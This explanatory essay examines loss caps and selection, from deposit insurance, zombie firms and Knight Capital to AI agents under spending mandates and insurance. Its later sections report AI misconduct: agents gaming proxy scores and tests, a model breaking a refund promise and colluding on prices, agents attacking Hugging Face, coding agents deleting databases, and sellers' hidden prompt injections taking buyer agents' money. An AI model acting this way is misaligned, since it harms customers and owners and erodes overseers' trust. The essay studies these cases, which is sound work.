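Insurance may have attracted reckless banks as well as making banks reckless. Some states let banks choose whether to join, and those that wanted to take risks may have been keener to do so. At least 35% of eligible banks in Kansas stayed out. Small rural banks had also campaigned for insurance because they expected to gain most from it. An earlier study by Aldunate, which covered fewer states and years, found faster growth in deposits but no effect on risk or failure. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference to its smaller sample, much of which falls in the wartime boom.

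### Clean-up costs that parents can avoid

A parent company is usually no more liable for its subsidiary's debts than any other shareholder. But the US Superfund law of 1980 lets the government make those responsible for a contaminated site pay to clean it up, and some federal courts once held a parent responsible merely because it was able to control the subsidiary that ran the site.

In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected that test in *United States v. Bestfoods*. It held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly ran the subsidiary's facility. The ruling therefore tightened the cap on parents' losses in some parts of the country and changed it little in others, where courts had already applied a narrow test.

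*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that plants increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% in areas where parent companies had gained stronger liability protection. The comparison covers ground pollution, such as waste in landfills, over five years. Many parents own several plants, so Akey and Appel could compare plants with the same parent. They could also compare plants that used the same chemicals.

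The increase came from the plants cutting back by 15% to 17% on changes to their production processes that would have reduced pollution, such as modifying equipment. It did not come from making more goods, since output and employment barely changed. The plants behaved rather like the workshop owner who took too little care against fire.

The increase in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with weaker finances. The cap should matter most there, because a parent gains little from protection if its subsidiary can pay for any clean-up itself. The increase also came mainly from companies whose executives were paid more when the share price became more volatile, so some managers could gain from risk while their own losses were limited.

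Clean-ups cost $43 million on average, and some claims against large companies ran to billions. When companies went bankrupt over such claims, the government recovered only a fraction of what it claimed. Shares in the parent companies most exposed to the case rose by about 1% around the time of the Supreme Court hearing, which suggests that investors understood the value of the new protection.

It is harder to tell whether the ruling affected which companies survived. More subsidiaries received high-risk credit scores, and the estimated effect on closures was large, but so imprecise that it could be zero. Even if a subsidiary closes, its parent may survive with the same managers and approach to safety. Akey and Appel therefore give good evidence that behaviour changed, but very little on whether bad policies were removed.

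Companies can also create such protection for themselves. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes research that associated one additional layer of companies between parent and plant with 39% more toxic emissions. This is much larger than the effect of *Bestfoods*, but it may partly reflect companies putting their dirtiest plants further down the structure, so it does not show that adding a layer makes a given plant pollute more.

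### Firms that their lenders keep alive

Evidence that refills slow the removal of weak firms comes from Japan after its property and share prices collapsed around 1990. A 2008 study by Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap examined "zombies", firms that would have failed without cheap credit from their banks.

They looked for firms that paid less interest than even the safest borrowers would have paid on the same debt. Suppose a firm owes 1,000 and the best borrowers pay 3%. The firm should pay at least 30 a year in interest, so if it pays only 10, its lenders are in effect giving it at least 20 a year. A healthy firm might occasionally get such terms, but a struggling one usually would not unless its bank wanted to keep it going.

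By this measure, between 5% and 15% of the listed firms in the sample were zombies until 1993. After 1994 the figure was above 25% every year. Banks kept lending partly because calling in a hopeless loan would have forced them to record a loss, which might have left them with less capital than regulators required. The lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model did not have this motive.

Caballero and his colleagues found that industries with many zombies created fewer new jobs, lost fewer old ones and were less productive. Healthy firms in those industries invested less and hired fewer people. A zombie can sell below cost for years and still keep its workers, so an efficient rival faces lower prices and higher wages. The refills therefore protected weak firms and reduced the advantage stronger firms should have had over them.

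This comparison is weaker evidence than a change in the law, because an industry in deep trouble will produce more zombies and also give its healthy firms less reason to invest, even if banks do nothing unusual. Caballero and his colleagues tried to address this by testing whether zombies widened the gap between themselves and healthy firms in the same industry. The productivity gap did widen, which a general slump would not easily explain.

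Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements later studied listed firms in 14 advanced economies. They counted a firm as a zombie if it was persistently unprofitable and had a low stock-market value. The share of zombies rose from 4% in the late 1980s to 15% in 2017. These figures cannot be compared directly with the Japanese ones because this definition does not require a bank subsidy, and a firm can meet it because its investors are patient.

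About a quarter of these zombies eventually left the market, and 60% stopped being zombies, so refills do save some firms that can recover. But the recovered firms did worse than firms that had never been zombies, and they often relapsed. A lender deciding whether to lend again would need to know whether a firm had changed how it operated or had only had a good year.

All of this evidence concerns firms with poor results, whatever the cause. Some may have had incoherent policies, while others may have made a product that people no longer wanted. A firm exploited by money pumps might last just as long if its bank couldn't tell why it was losing money.

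### Currency traders with limits on borrowing

People who trade currencies from home often borrow most of what they trade with. A trader with $1,000 and leverage of 200 to 1 can hold a position of $200,000. If the price moves against her by 0.5%, she loses her entire $1,000. At 50 to 1, the same move costs her $250.

Each trade also costs money because dealers buy at a slightly lower price than they sell. Suppose this difference is 0.02% and the trader has no useful information about future prices. If she buys and then sells when the price hasn't moved, she ends with no position and slightly less money, much as the fruit buyer did after three swaps. Each such round trip costs her 4% of her stake at 200 to 1 and 1% at 50 to 1. If she always borrows as much as she can, she will lose half her money to these costs alone after 17 round trips at 200 to 1, or 69 at 50 to 1.

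A limit on leverage can keep a losing trader in the market longer without improving her choices, although it could also improve them.

In October 2010, American regulators limited leverage for retail traders to 50 to 1 on the major currency pairs. In 2019, Rawley Heimer and Alp Simsek compared these traders with European traders, whom the rule did not affect. They found that the rule reduced trading volume by 23% and reduced losses among traders who had used high leverage by 40%.

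Some of the money that traders no longer lost would have gone to their brokers, whose operating capital fell by a quarter. The prices brokers quoted did not get worse for customers. The rule therefore seems to have reduced losses, at least for the traders who had borrowed most, without much harm to the market.

We can't tell from a 40% fall in losses whether losing traders then stayed longer. If they did, they might have used the extra time to learn, or lost the same amount more slowly.

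A 2022 study by Heimer and Alex Imas supports the more hopeful view. They examined the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. A trader might refuse to sell euros at $1.10 because she bought them at $1.20, but gladly sell them at that price if she bought them at $1.00. The euros have the same prospects either way, so, taxes aside, what she paid should not matter.

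Heimer and Imas found that limits on leverage weakened traders' habit of holding on to losing positions and improved the timing of their trades. A trader who can always borrow more can open a new position while keeping a losing one. If she can't borrow more, she has to close the losing position to free up money, so keeping it means giving up other opportunities. Heimer and Imas found the same result in two experiments, where they could rule out more of the other explanations.

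This is some of the best field evidence on how a cap affects inconsistent choices. The disposition effect can lead a trader to treat two identical positions differently because of how she came to own them, just as the forecaster gave one probability for "a late frost" and another for "a freeze in May". The effect is not a money pump, because it doesn't necessarily give anyone a sure profit. In this case, the cap reduced the mistake by forcing the trader to compare her options.

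The European Securities and Markets Authority went further in August 2018, when it restricted contracts for difference, which pay the change in an asset's price without the customer owning the asset. It capped leverage at between 2 to 1 and 30 to 1, depending on the asset, and required brokers to start closing positions once an account fell to half the money needed to support them. Retail customers could not lose more than was in their accounts.

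The first two rules are meant to stop losses, but the third shifts them to the broker if prices jump too fast for it to close the position. Prices had jumped that fast in January 2015, when Switzerland's central bank stopped holding down the franc and customers of the broker FXCM ended up owing it about $225 million. A broker that now has to bear such losses can require a larger deposit before a trade.

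When it announced the restrictions, the European regulator cited national studies in which between 74% and 89% of retail accounts lost money. It also made brokers publish the share of their own accounts that lost money. These figures don't prove that losing traders survive, because different people may be losing each year. Suppose 800 of a broker's 1,000 accounts lose money every year. The broker would publish a share of 80% whether the same 800 people kept topping up their accounts or 800 new people replaced them each year.

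Brad Barber, Terrance Odean and their colleagues followed individual day traders in Taiwan and reported in 2020 that unprofitable traders were more likely to quit than profitable ones. But this selection was slow, and enough losing traders stayed or kept trading heavily that people with a record of losses accounted for 74% of day-trading volume. The study did not compare traders under different loss caps, so it cannot show whether a cap would have made losing traders stay longer.

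A trader with a salary can also use it to refill her trading account. Her broker's rules may limit what she loses in a month, but only she, or someone who shares her bank account, is likely to notice how much she has lost over five years.

### Knight Capital and limits on automated orders

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In an order the following year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained that the loss occurred because a technician had missed one of the eight servers that sent out Knight's trading orders when installing new software.

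On that server, a signal intended for the new software activated an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped once the customer's order was filled. But Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares traded, so the function kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

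Some of these trades closely resembled a money pump. Nanex, a market data analysis company, reported that in one stock the program repeatedly bought at the sellers' higher price and sold at the buyers' lower price. Each pair of trades left Knight with the same number of shares and less money. Other traders could profit from this without working out Knight's preferences, because they only had to leave their ordinary offers in the market. Knight also ended up with billions of dollars of unintended positions, some in shares it had bought and others in shares it had sold without owning, and it lost more money getting out of them.

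Knight had a $2 million limit on positions in the account that collected the unwanted trades, but it had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. At that average pace, it would have passed the limit in less than a second.

The SEC had already adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

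Knight ceased to be an independent firm within a year because its losses weren't capped. Even so, investors refilled its capital within days, putting in $400 million in exchange for most of the old owners' share of the business. In 2013 Knight merged with a rival, Getco. A faulty program had nearly brought down a healthy firm, so Knight's exit is poor evidence of how well it usually traded.

A working limit would almost certainly have prevented most of Knight's loss, and the blocked orders would have alerted its staff, who needed a more obvious warning than the ones they had. Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems sent 97 internal emails that mentioned the old function, and nobody acted on them.

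The same limit would have done little to stop a smaller fault. If the program had lost $1,000 a day without building up a large position, it would never have reached the $2 million limit, and Knight might have kept losing money for years.

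## AI agents that act under budgets and liability limits

Knight Capital bore the losses from its own program, and its staff could correct the program. When an AI agent shops or pays bills, the party that bears the losses often can't correct the agent. The user loses money if the agent buys badly. A business, such as a travel site, deploys the agent, and a developer trains the model behind it and so largely determines its decision policy. The user can stop using the agent and the business can switch models, but usually only the developer can change how the model makes decisions.

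### Why a developer may leave small losses alone

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong advice about a refund. AI developers usually limit by contract what they could owe in such cases. OpenAI's consumer terms, which took effect in December 2024, limit what the company owes a customer to $100 or the customer's last twelve months of payments, whichever is more. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms set the same limit but use six months of payments instead of twelve.

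Developers also exclude liability for many indirect losses, such as lost profits. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding agents that deleted companies' working databases, and notes that providers' disclaimers often leave users with such losses.

The contract hardly matters when each user's loss is small. Suppose a million people use a shopping agent that overpays by $2 a month because it favours the first offer it receives. Each user loses $24 a year, and few would bring a claim over that amount, but together they lose $24 million. The developer could correct the fault for $500,000, but it would receive none of the users' savings.

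The developer earns $60 a year from each user. If the fault drives away 0.5% of them, correcting it is worth $300,000 a year. If another 1% complain or claim, and each case costs $15 to handle, that adds $150,000. The total is still less than the cost of the correction, so a developer that looks one year ahead leaves the fault alone. In general, it corrects a fault when

*N*(*sm* + *pc*) > *R*,

where *N* is the number of users, *s* the share who would leave, *m* the yearly profit on each, *p* the share who would claim, *c* the cost of a claim and *R* the cost of the correction.

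Users' losses affect this decision only if they lead users to leave or make claims. Suppose that without a spending cap, each user would lose $20 a month and 5% would leave. The correction would then be worth $3 million, so the developer would make it. If that took six weeks, each user would have lost about $28, little more than they would lose in a year under the cap. A low cap can keep losses too small for anyone to act on, as with the firm that never audited its purchasing agent.

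Large customers can change this. A company with 10,000 staff using the agent loses $240,000 a year, so it has a reason to measure the fault and threaten to switch. The developer may also correct the fault for other reasons, such as to get a better score on a published test.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

In April, Fortune (2026) described the use of shopping agents as relatively limited, despite interest from technology companies and banks. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making live purchases from European merchants within limits that cardholders had set.

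When an agent buys the wrong thing in the United States, the outcome depends mostly on whether the user authorized the payment, and much less on whether the agent chose well. The law firm Goodwin's guide *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains how the outcome varies by payment method.

| Payment | If the agent exceeds its instructions | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account (Regulation E) | The payment still counts as authorized, because the user gave the agent access | The user |
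| By consumer credit card (Regulation Z) | The payment is arguably authorized, but the user can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed | The merchant, if the dispute succeeds |
| By business payment order or wire transfer (Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A) | The payment binds the customer if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith | The customer |

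Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled. But the CBA, an association of American consumer banks, concluded after a symposium that it is unclear how existing consumer rules apply to agents' payments. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may bear some of the losses, because the "errors" for which Regulation E makes them liable include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones.

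The law is less clear when a user blames the company that provided the agent. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user specified, but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that she obviously wanted a ticket she could use. Courts would have to decide such cases one by one, based on what each user asked for and what records exist.

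A payment company can promise more than the law requires. In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express commits to protecting American cardholders in the future from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered with the company and must have sent it the purchase instruction that the cardholder approved. The protection covers the full price and other reasonable costs, but the cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible.

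If a cardholder asked for a blue raincoat under $80 and her agent bought a red one, she could claim. If she asked for a "really nice" raincoat, she probably could not, because American Express may refuse claims that depend on taste. She also couldn't claim if the agent paid $79 for a blue raincoat that another store was selling for $50. American Express's promise covers departures from an instruction, but an agent with circular preferences can lose money while following its instructions exactly.

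This arrangement could still help remove bad agents. American Express would see errors from many users and pay for them, so it would have a reason to take a careless agent off its register even if no single cardholder lost much. But it would see only the errors people reported. According to a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute code specific to agents, which would make such errors harder to count.

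### What a spending mandate can block

A spending mandate is a principal's instruction that fixes what an agent may buy, for how much and until when. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) suggest separating three steps. The AI agent interprets the user's wishes and proposes a purchase. A program with fixed rules then decides whether the user has authorized it, and the payment system moves the money. The agent may respond differently to the same request on different days, but the program always gives the same answer to the same proposal.

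Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses digitally signed mandates to record what a user allows an agent to buy. The user signs the final basket if she is present, or signs her conditions in advance if she will be away.

Suppose the firm with the fruit buyer can sign either a narrow mandate for five crates of apples by Friday, at no more than 20 per crate, or a broad one for any fruit, up to 100 in total.

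| The agent proposes | Narrow mandate | Broad mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Five crates of apples at 19 each, on Thursday | Pays 95 | Pays 95 |
| Five crates of apples at 20.20 each | Declines | Declines |
| Swapping apples for quinces, for a fee of 1 | Declines | Pays 1 |
| Ninety-nine more swaps | Declines | Pays 99 |

The narrow mandate stops the money pump at the first swap, while the broad one only limits total spending. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to run automatic checks that differ in the same way. A check on each order's price catches mistakes that a limit on total capital would let through.

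A narrow mandate also blocks useful purchases. Participants in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds the right product for £202. They thought merchants would have to decide how far to let agents exceed their mandates. They also observed that a well-scoped mandate settles many later questions about liability. But they expected users to give instructions in open-ended conversation, which makes it much less clear what the users have agreed to.

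Card networks have started to require some form of mandate. Visa released its framework on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records. These rules make it easier to show that an agent exceeded its mandate, but they do not test whether it spends well within that mandate.

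### Companies run by AI agents

Sometimes nobody can tell which agent caused a loss. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an agent improve his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. One of these agents connects the house to a defence contractor's network, and three months later some of them no longer exist.

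One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Its human owners would have to identify themselves, and every action it took would need a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the action to the A-corp and its owners.

Arbel and colleagues also expect selection to give A-corps consistent goals. An AI manager that hands the certificate to agents with other goals may lose the A-corp's money to them. Badly governed A-corps would run out of money and computing power and "die", leaving those whose agents pursue the same goals. The survivors would then respond to the threat of damages, because paying damages would leave less money for those goals.

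This argument relies on failing A-corps exiting the market, so it doesn't hold if an owner can put new money into one or start another with the same AI manager. Registration would at least let a court or insurer see that the old and new A-corps had the same owner.

The A-corp's own assets also cap what it can pay, so its victims bear the rest of the loss unless someone else is liable. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For other harm, an A-corp would have the same reason as the judgment-proof workshop owner to take too little care. Selection would remove A-corps that waste their own money, but it could favour those that make coherent decisions while taking risks at other people's expense.

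### The case for compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to meet such promises to pay. Trout, who would require frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophes, thinks they are less careful for several reasons besides limited assets, including competition for customers, overconfident founders, and the hope of a government rescue.

Trout sees much less to gain from requiring insurance for everyday faults, because customers can punish those by leaving. He would prefer a specialized insurer that covers all the large developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Such an insurer would not help the shopper who overpays by $2 a month. Trout also describes critics who have found insurers underpricing risk to win business or accepting superficial compliance as evidence of safety.

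Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is still "silent", meaning that it falls under general policies whose premiums do not reflect it. Some insurers have begun to exclude it. A business with silent cover pays no more for a reckless agent than for a careful one. Trout's employer has a commercial interest in insurance for AI agents.

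Many agents could fail together, because three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10,000. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $1 million a year and will rarely pay much more. But if 3,000 of the agents use the same model and a faulty update makes them all fail, the insurer owes $30 million at once.

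In a simulated insurance portfolio, Xu and colleagues found that charging one price to everyone who used the same AI product made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 for each task they insured. Some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Basing prices on what each agent was doing, and for whom, removed most of this mispricing.

Accurate prices move losses to the right party but don't prevent them, so Xu and colleagues also tested a rule that intervenes before an agent takes a risky action. On 1,000 records of real coding agents, the rule reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. However, they calculated those losses from assumptions about each customer's assets, not from insurance claims.

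### An agent whose reward escapes the loss

Competition might discipline agents even without insurance, because agents that waste a firm's resources reduce its profit. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models how far this discipline goes.

In his model, a firm gives an agent *A* units of computing capacity. The agent uses *b* of them for an unauthorized task, such as passing a performance test without doing the intended work, and the rest for production. It chooses *b* to maximize

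*J* = *m*(*X*)Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*).

Here Π is the firm's profit, and *f* is a proxy score, the apparent achievement that the agent values but the owner does not. *X* is the total capacity that all agents divert. Diversion raises the probability *q* of a common loss, after which only a fraction ρ of everyone's income remains. The expected share of profit that remains is therefore *m* = 1 − *q* + ρ*q*.

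The common loss reduces the first term of *J* but not the second, so the agent's proxy score has, in effect, a loss cap of zero. Pinter justifies this with the example of a coding agent that gets credit for passing a test today, whatever happens to the firm's income later.

When agents divert more capacity, workers have fewer useful AI services to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less. But more diversion also makes a common loss more likely. This reduces the expected profit from useful work while leaving the proxy score as attractive as before, which gives agents a reason to divert more.

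The numbers below are invented to show how this can produce two equilibria. Each agent diverts either 10 or 40 units. Diverting 40 adds 15 to its proxy score and costs the firm 20 in profit, or 21 after wages fall. After a common loss, 40% of income remains.

| Other agents divert | Chance of common loss | Share of profit expected to survive | Expected profit lost by diverting 40 | Gain in proxy score | Agent diverts |
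|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.94 | 18.8 | 15 | 10 |
| 40 | 50% | 0.70 | 14.7 | 15 | 40 |

Each agent does best to divert little if the others divert little, and a lot if they divert a lot, even though heavy diversion makes the common loss more likely. If the chance of a loss stayed at 10% whatever the agents did, an agent would always lose more than it gained by diverting 40, and only the equilibrium with little diversion would remain.

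More checking by owners does not always help. In Pinter's model, when all firms pay for more verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. Shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off.

Pinter asked several advanced language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion. This is weak evidence because the models were in effect guessing the preferences of systems like themselves.

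Pinter holds the agent's objective fixed, so his model explains how prices and risks change an agent's incentives, but not which kinds of agent firms would keep.

### Selection among agents that share with people

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies that second question in a simulated economy. Agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and two farms must trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Each period, some farms die, and the survivors take over the vacant places in proportion to what they invested.

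Suppose 90 agents each make one unit of beer and send half to humans, and 10 selfish agents each make one unit and keep it all. The generous agents invest 45 units in total and the selfish ones 10, so the selfish agents win 18% of the vacant farms even though they are 10% of the population. In Chassang's simulations, where a language model made each agent's choices from a short written constitution, simple generosity soon disappeared.

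Generous agents can protect themselves by refusing to trade with selfish ones. If farms meet at random and a share *x* of them are selfish, a selfish agent invests *x* on average, because it can trade only with other selfish agents, and a generous agent invests (1 − *x*)/2. The generous agents do better as long as *x* is below one third. Above that share, the refusals hurt them more than they hurt the selfish agents.

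The strictest enforcers in Chassang's simulations lasted longer than simple altruists but then collapsed abruptly. Agents did best if they shared and refused trades only while they were a large enough majority. These results assume that agents can read one another's constitutions before trading.

This economy has no cap on losses. If a principal gave every farm the same money for expansion, regardless of how much each farm had kept for itself, selfish agents would lose their advantage. Such a refill slows selection against whichever policy is losing, which here is the one people would want to keep.

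Chassang also discusses the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026. *Alignment by Socialization* describes about 1,200 agents that shared a message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Chassang thinks that ideas spread among the agents, not that the agents multiplied. A budget limits how many copies of itself an agent can pay for, but does little to stop it from persuading other agents.

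### Preference cycles in language models

Experiments can test whether real models have preferences that a seller could exploit. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety asked language models to compare pairs from a list of 500 outcomes. They reported in 2025 that larger models were less likely to have cyclic preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes, with the chance falling below 1% in the largest. *AI Revealed Preferences* found a similar but less certain trend across 20 models.

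A low rate of preference cycles may not protect an agent from a seller who can search for them with little effort. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a rate of 0.1% would leave roughly 20,000 cycles. To profit, the seller would still have to find a cycle among things the agent could buy, and the agent would have to pay for each swap.

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that some incoherence is unavoidable because a language model predicts which words are likely to come next, which is a different task from working out which action has the highest value. Suppose a model gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked if A is true, 0.4 when asked if B is true, and 0.8 when asked if A or B is true. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will answer that A is false and B is false, but that A or B is true.

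Preferences can fail in the same way. Suppose a model puts equal weight on three rankings of fruit, from best to worst: apples, pears, quinces; pears, quinces, apples; and quinces, apples, pears. Apples rank above pears in two rankings, pears above quinces in two, and quinces above apples in two. If the model compares each pair separately and gives the likelier answer, it has the fruit buyer's circular preferences.

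Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities reflect the meaning of the sentences and that the model is uncertain about what is preferable. He also accepts that a model may avoid these conflicts within one conversation, where it can consider its earlier answers. An agent that starts afresh for each purchase would be easier to exploit than one that keeps a record. His argument is about whether cycles exist, so it is compatible with Mazeika's finding that they are rare.

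He suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. A loss cap would also hinder this, because it would limit how much each round could take, and refills would replace what was taken.

### Agents that run shops and buy in markets

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

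Some of the agent's losses were close to sure losses. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15.

Anthropic kept the shop open. In a second phase it used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent better records of its costs, and added another agent as its manager. Weeks with losses became rare. As the principal, Anthropic had paid for the mistakes, seen them and changed the policy, as the firm with the fruit buyer could have done. But Anthropic was running the shop to study it, so it had much more reason to look for mistakes than an ordinary owner would. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar shop later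 that year, its reporters talked the agent into giving away most of its stock, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to stop if it cannot pay for ten days in a row. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, but its worst run finished below $500. A principal who saw only one run could easily have kept or replaced the agent because of luck.

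In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a newer version of the simulation. Andon Labs reported that the model had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and had coordinated prices with rival sellers. A principal who selected agents by final balance would have favoured this behaviour, because customers bore the cost.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested buying agents in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. The agents tended to accept the first offer, so replying fast gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering a better product. A budget gives little protection against this, as with the shopper whom the arbitrageur exploited. Some sellers also hid instructions in their messages, and they could capture all the payments when the buyer was GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b or Qwen3-4b. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these instructions.

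### Gambling with fixed and free stakes

Researchers at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea gave language models $100 each to play a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average. The models could stop at any time. In some games they had to bet $10 each time, and in others they could choose any bet from $5 to $100.

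| Model | Went broke with fixed bets | Went broke with free bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |

Bet size alone explains part of the difference. A model that bets all $100 at once has a 70% chance of going broke immediately. One that bets $10 at a time has less than a 3% chance of going broke within ten rounds, because it would have to lose all ten. Still, the models that could choose their bet size could have bet $5 or stopped, and many bet more. These were small models even in 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

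The experiment varied the limit on each bet, but a model could lose at most $100 in either version. It also did not replace the models that lost. Project Vend included replacement but did not compare loss caps, and the vending simulation gave every agent the same stake. None of the studies of AI agents described here both varies the loss cap and tracks which policies are kept.

### Training with clipped losses or a safety filter

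Training is a form of selection. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned more.

DeepMind's Atari-playing programs of 2015 learned from clipped rewards, in which every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1. Suppose an action gains 1 six times in ten and loses 100 otherwise. Its true average is −39.4, but its clipped average is +0.2, so the program learns to take it. An action that always loses 5 scores −1, so the program learns to avoid it if doing nothing is an option. Clipping, much like limited liability, can therefore make a bad gamble look worth taking, but not a sure loss.

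A safety filter blocks dangerous actions instead of hiding the losses they cause. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described such a filter, which they called a shield. When the program chooses an unsafe action, the shield replaces it with a safe one.

What the agent learns depends on how the designer scores the blocked attempt. Suppose a purchasing agent tries to pay 150, the shield makes it buy a similar item for 95, and the agent receives the full reward for a good purchase. It has no reason to stop trying to pay 150, and it may pay that much if someone removes the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield must then stay in place after training. Their method also allows the designer to penalize the attempt, which teaches the agent to avoid it but does not guarantee that the final policy is safe.

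Without a filter to block catastrophic actions, penalties can fail to eliminate them. In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues trained Atari programs that were penalized for such actions but could still take them. The programs never completely stopped doing so, because once they had learned to avoid a catastrophe, they encountered it less often and began to forget how to avoid it.

*Alignment by Socialization* models how fast such learning can be undone. Its learner counts its past rewards for finishing the task and for following a rule of conduct, and chooses between the two in proportion to those counts. A learner with 80 rewards for conduct and 20 for the task breaks the rule 20% of the time. If it then moves to a setting that rewards only the task, it needs 60 more experiences before it breaks the rule half the time. With twice as much earlier experience in the same proportions, it would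 need 120. A learner that remembers only its last 50 experiences would need about 19.

Violations increase well before that point. After ten experiences in the new setting, the first learner breaks the rule 27% of the time. Even a learner with a 1% chance of breaking it on each decision has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred decisions. If one violation can end a deployment, a hard prohibition is safer than learned restraint. However, a mistaken prohibition also does harm, because the agent cannot correct it through experience.

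These are reasons to doubt that an agent trained with capped losses will stay careful once the cap is removed, but neither the model nor the Atari studies included an agent that spends money. Before raising its agent's budget after a year without losses, a firm would need to know whether the agent had chosen well or the bank had kept declining its payments.
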